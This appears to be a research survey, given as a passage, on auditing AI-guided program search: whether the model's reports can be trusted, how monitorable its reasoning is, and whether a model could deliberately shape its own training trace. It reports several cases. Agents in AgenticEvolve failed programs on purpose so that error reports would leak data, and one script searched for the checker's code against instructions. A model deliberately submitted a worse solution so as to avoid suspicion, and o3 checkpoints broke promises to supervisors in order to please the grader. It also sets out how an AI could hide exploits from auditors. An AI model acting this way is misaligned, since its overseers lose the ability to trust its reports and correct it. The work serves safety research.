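Pan and colleagues found no clear difference in prediction error between kept and discarded candidates, and little correlation between the errors of parents and their offspring. They compared candidates across 1,214 selection events, matching them by run, round and the rank of their parents. For kept candidates, the error in the stated probability was 0.039 higher and the error in the predicted range of ranks was 0.146 ranges lower, but differences of this size could easily arise by chance. Across 1,018 pairs of parent and offspring, the correlations between their errors were −0.02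 and 0.06.

As a control, the researchers replaced the selection rule with a random choice from the archive for three of the hidden words, which made the search much worse. On one word, normal selection succeeded in all five runs, with a median of 446 guesses, while random selection succeeded in one, with a median of 1,828. Neither rule detectably favored accurate reports, but the test was not designed to prove that they affect reports equally.

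The lack of inheritance is unsurprising, because one model with fixed weights wrote all the reports in a run. The next prompt includes a candidate's category, text and stored reason, but none of these helps the model better judge the candidate's chances of success. In Yang and Shi's experiments, by contrast, search could accumulate useful rules in the candidate's own text.

The audit covers one word game and three models of 12 to 14 billion parameters, which are far smaller than the strongest current models. Programs also give a model more to reason about than single words do, and real test suites seldom provide feedback as exact as the game's. Pan and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on program synthesis, with partial credit for passing some tests, and on interactive theorem proving.

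### A rejected program and the reason beside it

The checker can rerun a rejected program that the guidance model proposed, and the result doesn't depend on what the model wrote about the program. A rationale is a claim about what the model did, and how to test it depends on the claim. The table gives invented examples from a program search.

| Entry in the trace | How an auditor could test it |
|---|---|
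| The program | Run it again |
| "This should pass 90% of the tests" | Compare the prediction with the score |
| "This replaces the sorting step" | Compare the program with its parent |
| "The last version timed out, so I made it faster" | Replay the prompt without the timeout message |
| "I want a method that works on every list" | Replay the prompt with several different checkers |

The checker's usual output shows only whether the prediction was right. Testing a claim about causes requires replays, and even several replays leave a claim about an aim uncertain. In the sorting search, for example, guide S could have written the last sentence in the table beside every program while aiming only to pass the visible examples.

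The hint test also works better in program search than on multiple-choice questions. An auditor could take a stored prompt, add the answer to a held-out test, and check whether the new program contains that answer and whether the rationale mentions it. With multiple-choice questions, researchers have to infer that the model used a hint from a changed answer, which may be a coincidence. A long, specific answer that appears in both the prompt and the program is much stronger evidence that the model used the hint.

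### The case for reading the reasons

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that reading a model's reasoning is worthwhile even though it will miss some misbehaviour, as every known method of oversight does. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* supports this with experimental evidence that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The underlying study, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores a monitor by multiplying the share of bad cases it flags by the share of good cases it does not flag, so a monitor cannot do well by flagging everything.

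A rationale that describes an exploit is useful because an auditor can check it against the code. If a model writes that it will schedule only three of 300 transactions, the auditor can count how many the code schedules. Searching the rationales could also point to exploits that never scored highly, which the reruns by Oved and colleagues could miss.

Silence is weaker evidence, and its strength depends on how often the model acknowledges what it does. The figures here assume that a model never mentions a hint it didn't use. At the 79.4% acknowledgment rate that Young found for answers from unauthorized access, silence lowers the odds that the model used the hint by a factor of about 5. At the 35.5% rate for the model's supposed earlier answer, the factor is about 1.6. At the rate of under 2% in Anthropic's reinforcement learning experiment, silence lowers the odds by at most 2%.

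### When a report becomes a target

Pan and colleagues warn that rewarding a system for accurate reports, though an obvious way to improve them, would make the stated probability something the system optimizes rather than an independent report. In their experiment, the reports could be graded easily and fairly because the stated probability had no effect on which candidates survived.

Rewarding a model for accurately reporting its chance of success can favour useless proposals. Suppose a search scores each report by the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. A model that proposes a word with a 10% chance of success and reports 10% has an expected error of 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1², or 0.09. A model that proposes a word with no chance and reports 0% has an error of zero. Both models report the true probability, but the second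 earns the higher reward. A search that combined this reward with the game's rank would have to trade one against the other.

Rewarding reasoning for how it reads creates a different problem. Chua and Evans asked GPT-4o to score pairs of responses, as a stand-in for the reward models that developers use in training. GPT-4o strongly preferred responses that concealed the hint. In the temple-mound example, the response that admitted deferring to the professor scored 0 and the one with the invented fact scored 9. Training on such scores would teach a model to write convincing reasons instead of true ones.

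Google observed a related effect in a small experimental run, according to a passage from its Gemini 4 Argon safety card in Cheng (2026), *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. When training put direct pressure on the model's reasoning, the share of reward hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the reward, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. But hiding the reasoning may not remove all the pressure. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* notes that the same weights often produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to look good can also change the reasoning.

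The choice of reward may affect monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output, without using a monitor or labels for good and bad behaviour. It improved monitorability in three models whose earlier training had made their reasoning less informative. The paper leaves open how well the gains survive further training or deliberate attempts at evasion.

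For evolutionary search, Pan and colleagues propose but do not test two ways to select for accurate reports while limiting the damage. The system could hide the grades from the model, or grade reports on separate proposals that never affect which candidates survive.

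## AgenticEvolve: programs submitted in order to fail

An auditor can rerun a rejected program and confirm that it fails, but the rerun doesn't show whether the program was meant to pass. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes searches in which language models wrote a few programs to fail on purpose. A successful program returned only its scores to the model, while a failed one also returned an error report, which could carry other information.

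### Agents with and without experiments

AgenticEvolve has an archive and islands, like OpenEvolve, but a language-model agent runs each island in one long conversation. The agent edits a candidate and submits it to the checker in a step called a commit. Between commits, it can write its own test scripts and run up to ten of them. It also chooses which archived programs to build on, which ordinary code does in OpenEvolve.

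To measure the value of the experiments, Peng and colleagues built a version called No-analysis, which has no tool for running scripts but is otherwise the same. They tested both versions and OpenEvolve with three language models on two tasks, packing items into bins as they arrive and scheduling jobs on machines. The checker's test cases were hidden, but the task description explained how to generate similar ones. Depending on the model, the bin-packing programs from the full version used on average 3.4–4.5% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 5.5–6.3% for No-analysis.

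In one run, the agent simulated a standard packing rule on 400 sequences of its own and found that 58% of the wasted space was in gaps too small for any item. After ten experiments, it committed a new rule that cut the excess on the hidden cases from 6.55% to 5.39%. In its description, the agent attributed the rule's numbers to policy iteration, but the stored scripts show that they came from coordinate descent. An auditor who had only the program and its description would have missed the error.

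### What the audit found

AgenticEvolve runs candidates and scripts as ordinary processes, without a sandbox to block access to other files. Peng and colleagues therefore audited the runs afterwards by examining the recorded code, feedback, script output and model reasoning, without executing any programs. They used pattern searches to flag file access, inspection of the running program's internals, references to locations on the host computer, and output of computed values. They then read each flagged item together with the model's next turn.

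For bin packing and scheduling, the audit covered all 90 reported runs and 13 earlier attempts that infrastructure failures had interrupted. The reported runs evaluated up to 10,800 candidates, of which 131 failed. In 120 of those cases, the error report revealed the location of the checker's files, but no program or script used that location.

In two No-analysis runs on bin packing, the model deliberately made programs fail so that the error report would return computed results. In one run, a DeepSeek model first tested whether a message would come back. A later program compared about 150 packing rules on sequences it had generated and returned their ranking. In the other run, a GLM model's program returned counts it had kept while the checker was running it.

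Neither program returned the sizes of the hidden items. The DeepSeek program ran an experiment that the full version would have allowed. The GLM program's counts came from the hidden test cases, which the full version's scripts could not access.

A more serious case occurred in a second set of experiments, where the task was to recover 12 known equations from data. No-analysis gave the model no data, only a score for each proposed equation. One equation described population growth with a periodic term whose frequency was hard to fit. During the original run on this problem, an error report revealed the location of the checker's files. Later candidates on the same island found the training data, used it to estimate the frequency, and returned the results in their error reports.

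Migration then carried the frequency to the other two islands. A program there could contain the right number as an ordinary constant, with nothing in its code to show how the search had obtained it. An auditor would have to trace the constant to its source through the archive.

### After the feedback restriction

Peng and colleagues replaced the original No-analysis runs on equations with new ones. In the new runs, a failed program returns only the type and location of the error, plus a message if the checker itself rejected the program. The system still archives the full output but withholds it from the model, so an auditor loses no evidence. In these runs, the system also rejects candidates that use file operations or unapproved code modules.

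The table summarizes the audits of the final runs, excluding the two other language-model systems that Peng and colleagues tested on equations.

| Runs | Records audited | Attempts to get extra information | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin packing and scheduling, all systems | 103 runs | Deliberate failures in two No-analysis runs; three scripts in the full version tried to reconstruct hidden cases | Computed results came back, but no hidden cases |
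| Equations, full version | 316 commits and 1,857 script runs | Scripts in five runs looked for test data or details of the true equation; one script looked for the checker's code | Scripts found only the training data they were allowed to use |
| Equations, No-analysis with restricted feedback | 3,988 commits | 14 commits in six runs | No data came back |

In one attempt, the agent reported that it had reconstructed the hidden bin-packing sequences, but only 1.1% of its items matched. With 81 possible sizes, random guessing would match about 1.2%.

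The restriction stopped data from coming back, but the agent still tried to get it in six of the 12 No-analysis runs on equations. In 13 of the 14 commits, it tried to return values through printed output or error messages, and in the other it tried to load the training data from guessed locations. Each time, the agent noted that nothing had come back and resumed the search. Attempts to find the data file became rarer, having occurred in seven of the original runs. The cause of the drop is unclear, because the new version changed the feedback, the checks on code and the prompt's description of the feedback all at once.

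Scores also give a search information it needs. In the new run on population growth, one island began submitting trial frequencies at its 54th commit and used the scores to choose the next ones. By its 107th commit it had reached 0.77605, compared with the true value of about 0.77606. This was a legitimate use of the checker, but many of these commits were measurements rather than serious proposals for the final equation.

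Restricting feedback can also make a search less effective. *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (2026) reports faster, more consistent searches and better programs when the model sees how a program's components behave as well as its overall score. AlphaEvolve lets the checker return diagnostic text with the scores, according to Google Cloud's *Context and prompt configuration*. A compromise is to allow detailed diagnostics from the checker but block text from the candidate.

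### Rejections as queries and messages

In the theory of program synthesis, submitting a candidate is often a way to query the checker. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) describes a learner that sends queries to an oracle, which plays the role of the checker. The learner can submit a program as a query, and the oracle returns an input that makes the program fail if it finds one. At each step, the learner outputs a pair (*q*, *c*), where *q* is its next query and *c* is its current best guess at the right program.

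An evolutionary archive usually records deliberate failures and failed attempts in the same way, so an auditor can't tell whether a rejected program was the model's best guess. In the DeepSeek run, the model first submitted a program that failed on purpose to test whether text would come back. The later program that returned the ranking passed it to the model's next turn. Neither program was a failed attempt to pack bins or a scoring exploit, since a failed program earns no points.

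Research on the video game Tetris shows that an observer can easily mistake information-gathering for error. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, separate pragmatic actions, which bring a player closer to a goal, from epistemic actions, which uncover information or make thinking easier. Players often rotate a falling piece more than its final position requires. These rotations look superfluous to an observer who assumes that every move is a step towards placing the piece.

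Apparently wasted moves can increase with skill. In *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill*, Maglio and Kirsh report that one Tetris player made extra rotations with 4% of pieces as a beginner, 5% at an intermediate level and 7% as an expert. If these rotations were mistakes, they should have become rarer with practice. The rate also depended on the shape of the piece, which makes slips of the finger an unlikely explanation, although the figures come from only one player.

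Treating queries as attempts can reverse an auditor's conclusion. In the invented sorting search, the log favoured the test-passing guide T over the generalizing guide G by 10.2 to 1, and each lookup table contributed a factor of 5. Suppose two of the four tables were queries to find out whether the checker had hidden examples, and the guides were equally likely to send such queries. Those two tables are not evidence for either guide. Removing them divides the ratio by 25, so the log now favours G by about 2.4 to 1.

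The same problem arises when an observer tries to infer an agent's preferences while it is still learning. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) points out that standard methods assume the agent already knows the value of its actions. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) studies an observer who sees which of several slot machines a learner plays but not the payouts. If the learner plays at random for a fixed period and then stays with the machine that paid best, the observer can tell from its choices which machine it preferred but not how much better that machine was. With certain other exploration rules, an observer who knows the rule can estimate the differences in payout.

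Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, try to recover what the learner currently believes about the payouts, which may be wrong. In one of their models, the learner chooses option *a* with probability

Φ((μₐ − κ)/σₐ).

Here μₐ is the learner's estimate of the option's value, σₐ is the uncertainty of that estimate, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The constant κ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the learner chooses option A 50% of the time and option B 16% of the time. Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(−1) is about 0.16, so A's estimated value is κ and B's is about κ − σ_B. These choices imply that the learner values B 2 points less than A if σ_B is 2 points, and 4 points less if σ_B is 4. An observer who ignored uncertainty could therefore think the learner values B highly when it is choosing B out of curiosity.

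This method requires repeated choices from a fixed list and becomes unreliable once the learner almost always picks the same option. A language model that keeps writing new programs has no fixed list to choose from, so for program search it is more practical to read the model's next turn. If the model uses a value from the error report, the failed program gave it information, whatever the program's original purpose. An auditor could also replay the next turn without the report and see whether the proposal changes. The auditor should decide in advance what counts as a query, because otherwise they could explain away any inconvenient rejection.

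### The innocent reading

The simplest explanation for the DeepSeek program is that a model without a tool for experiments found another way to run them. The comparison between the two versions shows that experiments were valuable. The published No-analysis prompt let the model choose what to investigate and did not forbid returning results through errors. Habit may also have played a part. On bin packing, 156 No-analysis programs contained print statements, although the system never returned printed output.

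*Learning to Solve and Optimize by Evolving Code* (2026) describes another system that encourages deliberate failures, CHECKMATE. Its prompt includes a "Failure Protocol", under which a program that can't produce a solution raises an error on purpose and attaches information that may help the model revise it. CHECKMATE distinguishes these intentional errors from crashes, timeouts and wrong answers. The same labels would help an auditor of other systems, but the auditor would still miss a deliberate failure that looked like an ordinary crash.

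The innocent explanation fits the population-growth run less well, because candidates in that run read data that No-analysis was designed to withhold. A lack of experiments also doesn't explain every case. In the full version, one agent already had a tool for experiments, but its script still searched outside its directory for the checker's code, despite an instruction in the prompt to stay inside.

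The model's deliberate failures gave it information through error reports that the researchers could also read. It may have been trying to write a better program, trying to raise the score, or repeating a common debugging habit. The audit contains no evidence that it intended to mislead an auditor.

### What the records left out

Peng and colleagues concluded that no program or script in the final runs obtained data that its method was not allowed to use. They based this on the recorded code, outputs and reasoning, and acknowledged that they could not rule out effects that those records don't show.

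The largest gap concerns LLM-SR, an earlier equation-discovery system run for comparison. It generated about 185 million tokens, 99% of them reasoning, but the records contain only the bodies of the functions it wrote. The auditors checked the code of 12,012 samples and found no file access or attempts to output values, but they could not read the reasoning behind the code.

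## Search loops that retrain on their own records, and whether a model could shape them

The guidance models in AgenticEvolve had fixed weights, so a program written to fail could affect only the rest of its own run. Other systems train the guidance model on the search trace, so a rejected candidate can change what the model proposes in later searches. A model with long-term aims might therefore have a reason to influence what the trace contains.

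### SOAR: failed programs as solutions to other tasks

*Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) describes SOAR, which alternates between searching for programs and fine-tuning the language model that wrote them. Its tasks come from ARC, a benchmark of puzzles about coloured grids. Each puzzle gives a few input grids with their outputs, and the program has to apply the same transformation to new inputs. For each puzzle, the model writes 3,000 programs and then attempts 3,000 repairs, mostly of the promising ones.

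The search finds no correct program for most puzzles, so SOAR relabels its failures. It replaces the required outputs with the ones a failed program produced, which makes that program a correct solution to a new task. In the invented sorting search, for example, reverse(x) fails to sort [3, 1, 2], but it solves the task of turning [3, 1, 2] into [2, 1, 3].

If *f* is the program, *x* the example inputs and *x*′ the test inputs, fine-tuning adjusts the weights θ to minimize the average of

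−log *P*_θ(*f* | *x*, *f*(*x*), *x*′).

The model becomes more likely to write *f* when given the outputs that *f* produces. The formula has no penalty for failing the original task.

The search produces 2.4 million programs for the 400 training puzzles, and SOAR trains on at most 50 per puzzle, under 1% of the total. Pourcel and colleagues compared several ways of choosing those programs, using a 14-billion-parameter model.

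| Programs used for fine-tuning | Training puzzles solved with 3,000 samples |
|---|---|
| None | 29.3% |
| Up to 50 correct programs | 34.7% |
| 50 random programs, relabelled | 32.4% |
| The 50 most accurate, relabelled | 34.3% |
| The 25 most accurate and 25 least accurate, relabelled | 36.5% |

Half of the best training set consists of the search's worst programs. A model trained on this set solved only about seven more puzzles out of 400 than one trained on correct programs alone, and training on randomly chosen programs did worse than training on correct ones, so the benefit of failures depends on how the system selects them. The system also uses rejected programs to train the model to make repairs, with the failed program in the prompt and the successful repair as the target. Repair training alone raised the share of puzzles solved after the full search from 34.8% to 42.9%.

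After several rounds, including some on the test puzzles, the 7-billion-parameter model's test score rose from 14.3% to 36.3%. The largest model's score rose from 26.3% to 45.5%, and all five models voting together solved 52%.

SOAR starts each round's fine-tuning from the original base model, so what one round's model learned can reach the next only through the selected programs. Those programs can also affect other models. Pourcel and colleagues pooled the programs from every round and all five models, then trained new models on a selection. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 33.0% of the test puzzles after this training, compared with 19.9% after training on programs from its own searches.

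When a lookup table passes every visible example, relabelling leaves those examples unchanged because the table already produces the required outputs. The resulting training pair teaches the model to answer the original prompt with a table, without any sign that the table fails on the test input. On training puzzles, SOAR uses the test answers to rank programs, so fully correct ones come first. On test puzzles it can use only the visible examples, so a table ties with a general solution. Repeated rounds could therefore make a generalizing guide like G propose programs more like those of T, which aims only to pass the visible examples, even without the model aiming to change itself.

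### ThetaEvolve: training during the search

*ThetaEvolve* describes a system that updates the model while the search is running. At each step, the system picks 32 parent programs from the archive and prompts the model for 16 new versions of each, 512 in total. It assigns a reward to every reply.

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| No edit in the required format | −0.4 |
| No real change to the parent | −0.3 |
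| Crash, timeout or other failure to produce a solution | −0.2 |
| Invalid solution, such as overlapping circles | −0.1 |
| Valid solution | The score, rescaled on some tasks |

The system also penalizes copies of any program already in the archive, so the stored record affects the reward for later proposals.

The update uses GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares replies to the same prompt. In its standard form, reply *i* with reward *r*ᵢ has the advantage

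*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards,

where the mean and standard deviation cover the 16 replies. Training makes replies with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

A rejected program therefore usually makes the model less likely to write similar ones, but it can also make them more likely. Suppose 15 of the 16 replies contain no usable edit and the other produces overlapping circles. That program's reward of −0.1 is well above the group's average, so its advantage is nearly 4 and the model becomes more likely to write it again. If all 16 replies fail in the same way, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the weights. An auditor needs the rewards of the whole group to tell how a rejection affected training.

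The table gives average final scores over three runs. The runs without training had three times as many steps as the runs with training for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and about one and a half times as many for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Task | Better score | 1.5B, trained | 1.5B, untrained | 8B, trained | 8B, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing | Higher | 2.350 | 2.099 | 2.63598 | 2.63595 |
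| Third autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.641 | 1.677 | 1.521 | 1.549 |
| Hadamard matrix | Higher | 0.481 | 0.492 | 0.570 | 0.552 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | not tested | not tested | 0.944 | 0.942 |

Training helped in every comparison except the smaller model's average on the matrix task, where the trained model's best run was still ahead. In a control experiment, the designers rewarded the smaller model only for well-formed edits that changed the program. It scored 1.678 on the third inequality, no better than without training, so the gain from training came from the checker's scores rather than from practice with the format.

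The designers stopped updating the smaller model after 150 steps of training on circle packing. It then improved programs faster than the original model did, both on circle packing and on problems it had not trained on. In a system like this, the record of one search can affect proposals in a later, unrelated search.

### Traits that spread without a plan

Retraining can make whole classes of proposal disappear from a log without any strategy on the model's part. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) trained a model on the results of its own research ideas. By epoch 68, two ideas accounted for 119 of the 128 sampled. The paper found that training had made the model converge on a few ideas that were simple to implement. In SOAR, programs for solved puzzles also became less varied with each round, although variety on unsolved puzzles dropped at first and then levelled off.

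Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a formula for such changes. Let *s* measure how strongly a reply shows some trait, and let ω be the factor by which an update multiplies that reply's probability. For any trait that depends only on the prompt and the reply, the average level changes by

Cov(ω, *s*),

the covariance of the two across the model's replies. This is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average level of a trait changes under natural selection.

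Suppose half of a guide's proposals are lookup tables, and an update multiplies the probability of each table by 1.2 and of each general program by 0.8. The covariance between being a table and the multiplier is 0.1, so the share of tables rises by that amount, from 50% to 60%. If the guide never proposes tables, the covariance is zero and their share stays at zero. A model can therefore influence its own training through what it explores.

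A trait can also spread because it often accompanies success, even if the reward ignores it. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. In a small artificial setting with 512 prompts and 16 possible replies to each, the trait became more common when it correlated positively with reply quality and less common when it correlated negatively. They then trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that came with a hint from a user, rewarding only correct answers. The formula closely predicted how the model's tendency to follow wrong hints changed. A comment style or a habit of hard-coding answers could spread through a search loop in the same way.

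Training can also transmit a trait through data that show no sign of it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025) in which one language model, told to be obsessed with cats, continued sequences of numbers. A second model fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes became fond of cats too, although an auditor reading only the numbers would have found nothing about animals.

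The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. SOAR also uses LoRA, so this explanation doesn't rule out a similar effect there, though SOAR trains on programs rather than numbers. Subliminal learning would be an imprecise way to send a particular trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) studies teachers that prefer red, crimson, scarlet or vermilion, and finds that the student's preference for a related colour can grow more than its preference for the teacher's colour. With the vermilion teacher, for instance, red and scarlet overtook vermilion.

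An auditor would need to rule out these mechanisms before concluding that a model had deliberately shaped the loop. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Similar measurements of a search loop could show whether ordinary selection accounts for a change in the trace.

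### What deliberate shaping would require

A model would need a goal beyond the current task to shape the trace on purpose. It would also need to have information that people read the trace or that training uses it, and enough freedom over its proposals to change what the trace contains. Finally, it would have to accept worse search results when that goal conflicts with the task.

| Condition | DreamCoder's network | AlphaZero's network | Language model |
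|---|---|---|---|
| Aim beyond the task | No sign of one; training rewards predicting solutions | No sign of one; training rewards playing the current game well | Possible, perhaps from earlier training |
| Knowledge of how the record is used | Sees only one task's examples | Sees only the game position | Possible, from training text or the prompt |
| Freedom over proposals | A table of probabilities | Move probabilities and values | Any text it can write |
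| Acceptance of worse results | No reason without a further aim | No reason without a further aim | Possible, but depends on its aims |

DreamCoder and AlphaZero both train on records of their own searches, so their outputs affect their later weights. AlphaZero can reinforce a mistake this way. If the policy head gives a good move too low a probability, the search may visit the move too rarely to find that it is good, and training on the visit counts then keeps the probability low. But neither system's network receives any information about training or auditors, so it could not select an output for its effect on them.

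A language model could learn about training from its training text, even if the search prompt doesn't mention training. A long-term aim is less likely to come from ThetaEvolve's own training, which covers a single problem. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that more varied reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to reason about reward. If that is right, a guidance model is more likely to have learned such reasoning in earlier, broader training.

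### The argument from learned optimization

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) gives the standard argument that training could produce such an aim. It distinguishes the training process, which searches for weights that earn a high reward, from a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. Training selects the model for its behaviour, so the model's own objective only has to produce good behaviour in the cases that training covers, and may differ from the reward in other cases.

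"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls a model deceptively aligned if it behaves well during training to protect its objective from change. Such a model must have an objective that extends past the next weight update, understand that training is selecting it, and expect the threat of modification to end eventually. In a search loop, it would choose proposals partly for their effect on its next set of weights. The formula of Cao and colleagues does not determine whether an agent values an action for itself or for its consequences, and with retraining, those consequences can include changes to later versions of the model.

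The argument shows how such a model could arise, but not how likely it is. One objection is that high reward doesn't imply an internal objective. A model can reliably take rewarded actions without any concept of reward, a point that Højmark and colleagues, who study reward-seeking, credit to Turner (2022). ThetaEvolve's model may have learned only which kinds of edit tend to work.

Anthropic's *persona selection model* offers a different account of what training changes, in which a language model learns to simulate many human-like characters and later training refines one of them, the assistant. When Anthropic trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, Claude also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. Anthropic's explanation is that the model learned from this training what sort of character cheats. This account makes a newly invented, alien objective seem less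 likely, but a model in a search loop that kept training on scoring exploits might still become broadly misaligned, even if it had never planned to shape the trace.

### What it costs to leave no trace

If a system logs every proposal before checking it, a guidance model cannot propose an exploit and keep it out of the log. Any exploit that earns points leaves an entry, because a candidate can earn points only if the checker runs it. The model can still decline to propose an exploit, so a complete log can reveal the exploits it used but not those it would have used under other circumstances. The constraint is weaker in a system like ShinkaEvolve, which can drop candidates before archiving them, or where a model can test ideas in scripts that nobody records.

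Declining to propose exploits can slow the search. In the invented sorting search, guide T proposes lookup tables half the time and guide G 10% of the time. Suppose the checker has only the visible examples, so every table passes, and one in seven general programs passes, as in the earlier log. If a share *q* of T's proposals are tables, each proposal passes with probability *q* + (1 − *q*)/7. The last column shows how many entries an auditor who knew *q* would need, on average, to reach odds of 100 to 1 that the guide is T and not G.

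| Share of tables | Chance that a proposal passes | Average proposals per success | Entries needed to identify T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57% | 1.8 | 9 |
| 30% | 40% | 2.5 | 30 |
| 20% | 31% | 3.2 | 104 |
| 10% | 23% | 4.4 | No number is enough |

Perfect imitation of G makes T's search take 2.5 times as long. Partial imitation slows the search less and may be enough, because at 20% the auditor needs about as many entries as a typical EvoTrace run contains.

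Imitating G lengthens T's search more on difficult tasks. If only one general program in 100 passes, perfect imitation makes the search 4.6 times as long. But if the checker holds back an example that every table fails, T succeeds 1.8 times as often when it imitates G. Guide S is in this position, since it shares T's aim but proposes what G would. A strict checker therefore prevents exploits but makes the log less informative about the model's aim. An auditor who wants to separate T from G should use difficult tasks with a weak checker, where imitation greatly slows T's search.

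Retraining could have another drawback. If the next model learns from T's imitations, it may develop a lasting habit of writing general programs and lose the preference for tables that T was hiding.

Search performance alone is unlikely to reveal that a model is wasting proposals in this way. Pelleriti and colleagues found that most of a run's rounds go to branches that don't contribute to the best program. In runs of 100 rounds, the best program was a median of only six edits from the starting program on mathematical tasks and four on contest problems. Suppose a model wasted five of its 100 proposals, and each proposal had the same independent chance of success. A run that would normally succeed half the time would then succeed 48.2% of the time. Detecting this difference at the conventional 5% significance level and 80% power would take more than 12,000 runs of each kind.

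### Evidence on the separate conditions

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model's beliefs about its grader, the automated process that scores its output, affect its behaviour. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other stated the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

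The models came from different stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model responded much more strongly to what it had learned about the grader. Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to follow the grader over other authorities also rose during training, while choices between two authorities other than the grader changed little. Separately, a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to exploit its reward shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. A search loop that rewards scoring exploits might have a similar effect.

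The results are good evidence that some language models can use knowledge of how their output will be scored, and will act against their developers' stated wishes because of it. They are weaker evidence about long-term aims. Højmark and colleagues distinguish models that seek a high score for its own sake from models that seek it to protect another objective, but their test cannot tell the two apart. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the finding on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect.

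A toy experiment gave a model direct control over its training but produced no consistent result. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) let a 2-billion-parameter model choose the reward for each of its own answers. In half of the 60 runs, the prompt included a statement that the model was in training and could use this to shape itself. The runs began with the same weights and the same prompts in the same order, but ended with very different personalities, including a party loyalist and a model that praised its own answer as a "full Band 10/10". If the model had a strong, stable aim, the runs should have developed in a similar direction. A larger model might behave differently.

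There is also evidence that models will use search effort for something other than a good score. In AgenticEvolve, Peng and colleagues gave each island 30 submissions and counted failed ones against the total. Each deliberate failure therefore used up one of the model's 30 submissions, though apparently to help with the current task.

The closest case to deliberate shaping comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, as reported by Højmark and colleagues. A model gained unauthorized access to the correct labels for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". But the report describes a single submission rather than a search trace, and it doesn't mention any attempt to influence later training.

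None of the experiments on SOAR, ThetaEvolve, EvoTrace or AgenticEvolve shows a guidance model strategically shaping a synthesis trace. The method of Højmark and colleagues could test for this directly. Researchers could teach one copy of a guidance model that its archive will train its successor, teach another that the operators delete the archive after each run, and then give both the same search prompts. If the copies made different proposals, the likely cause would be their different beliefs about the archive, and if the first copy scored lower, the gap would measure how much performance it gave up. The researchers would still have to work out the model's goal, because a model might also propose unusual programs to give its successor better examples.
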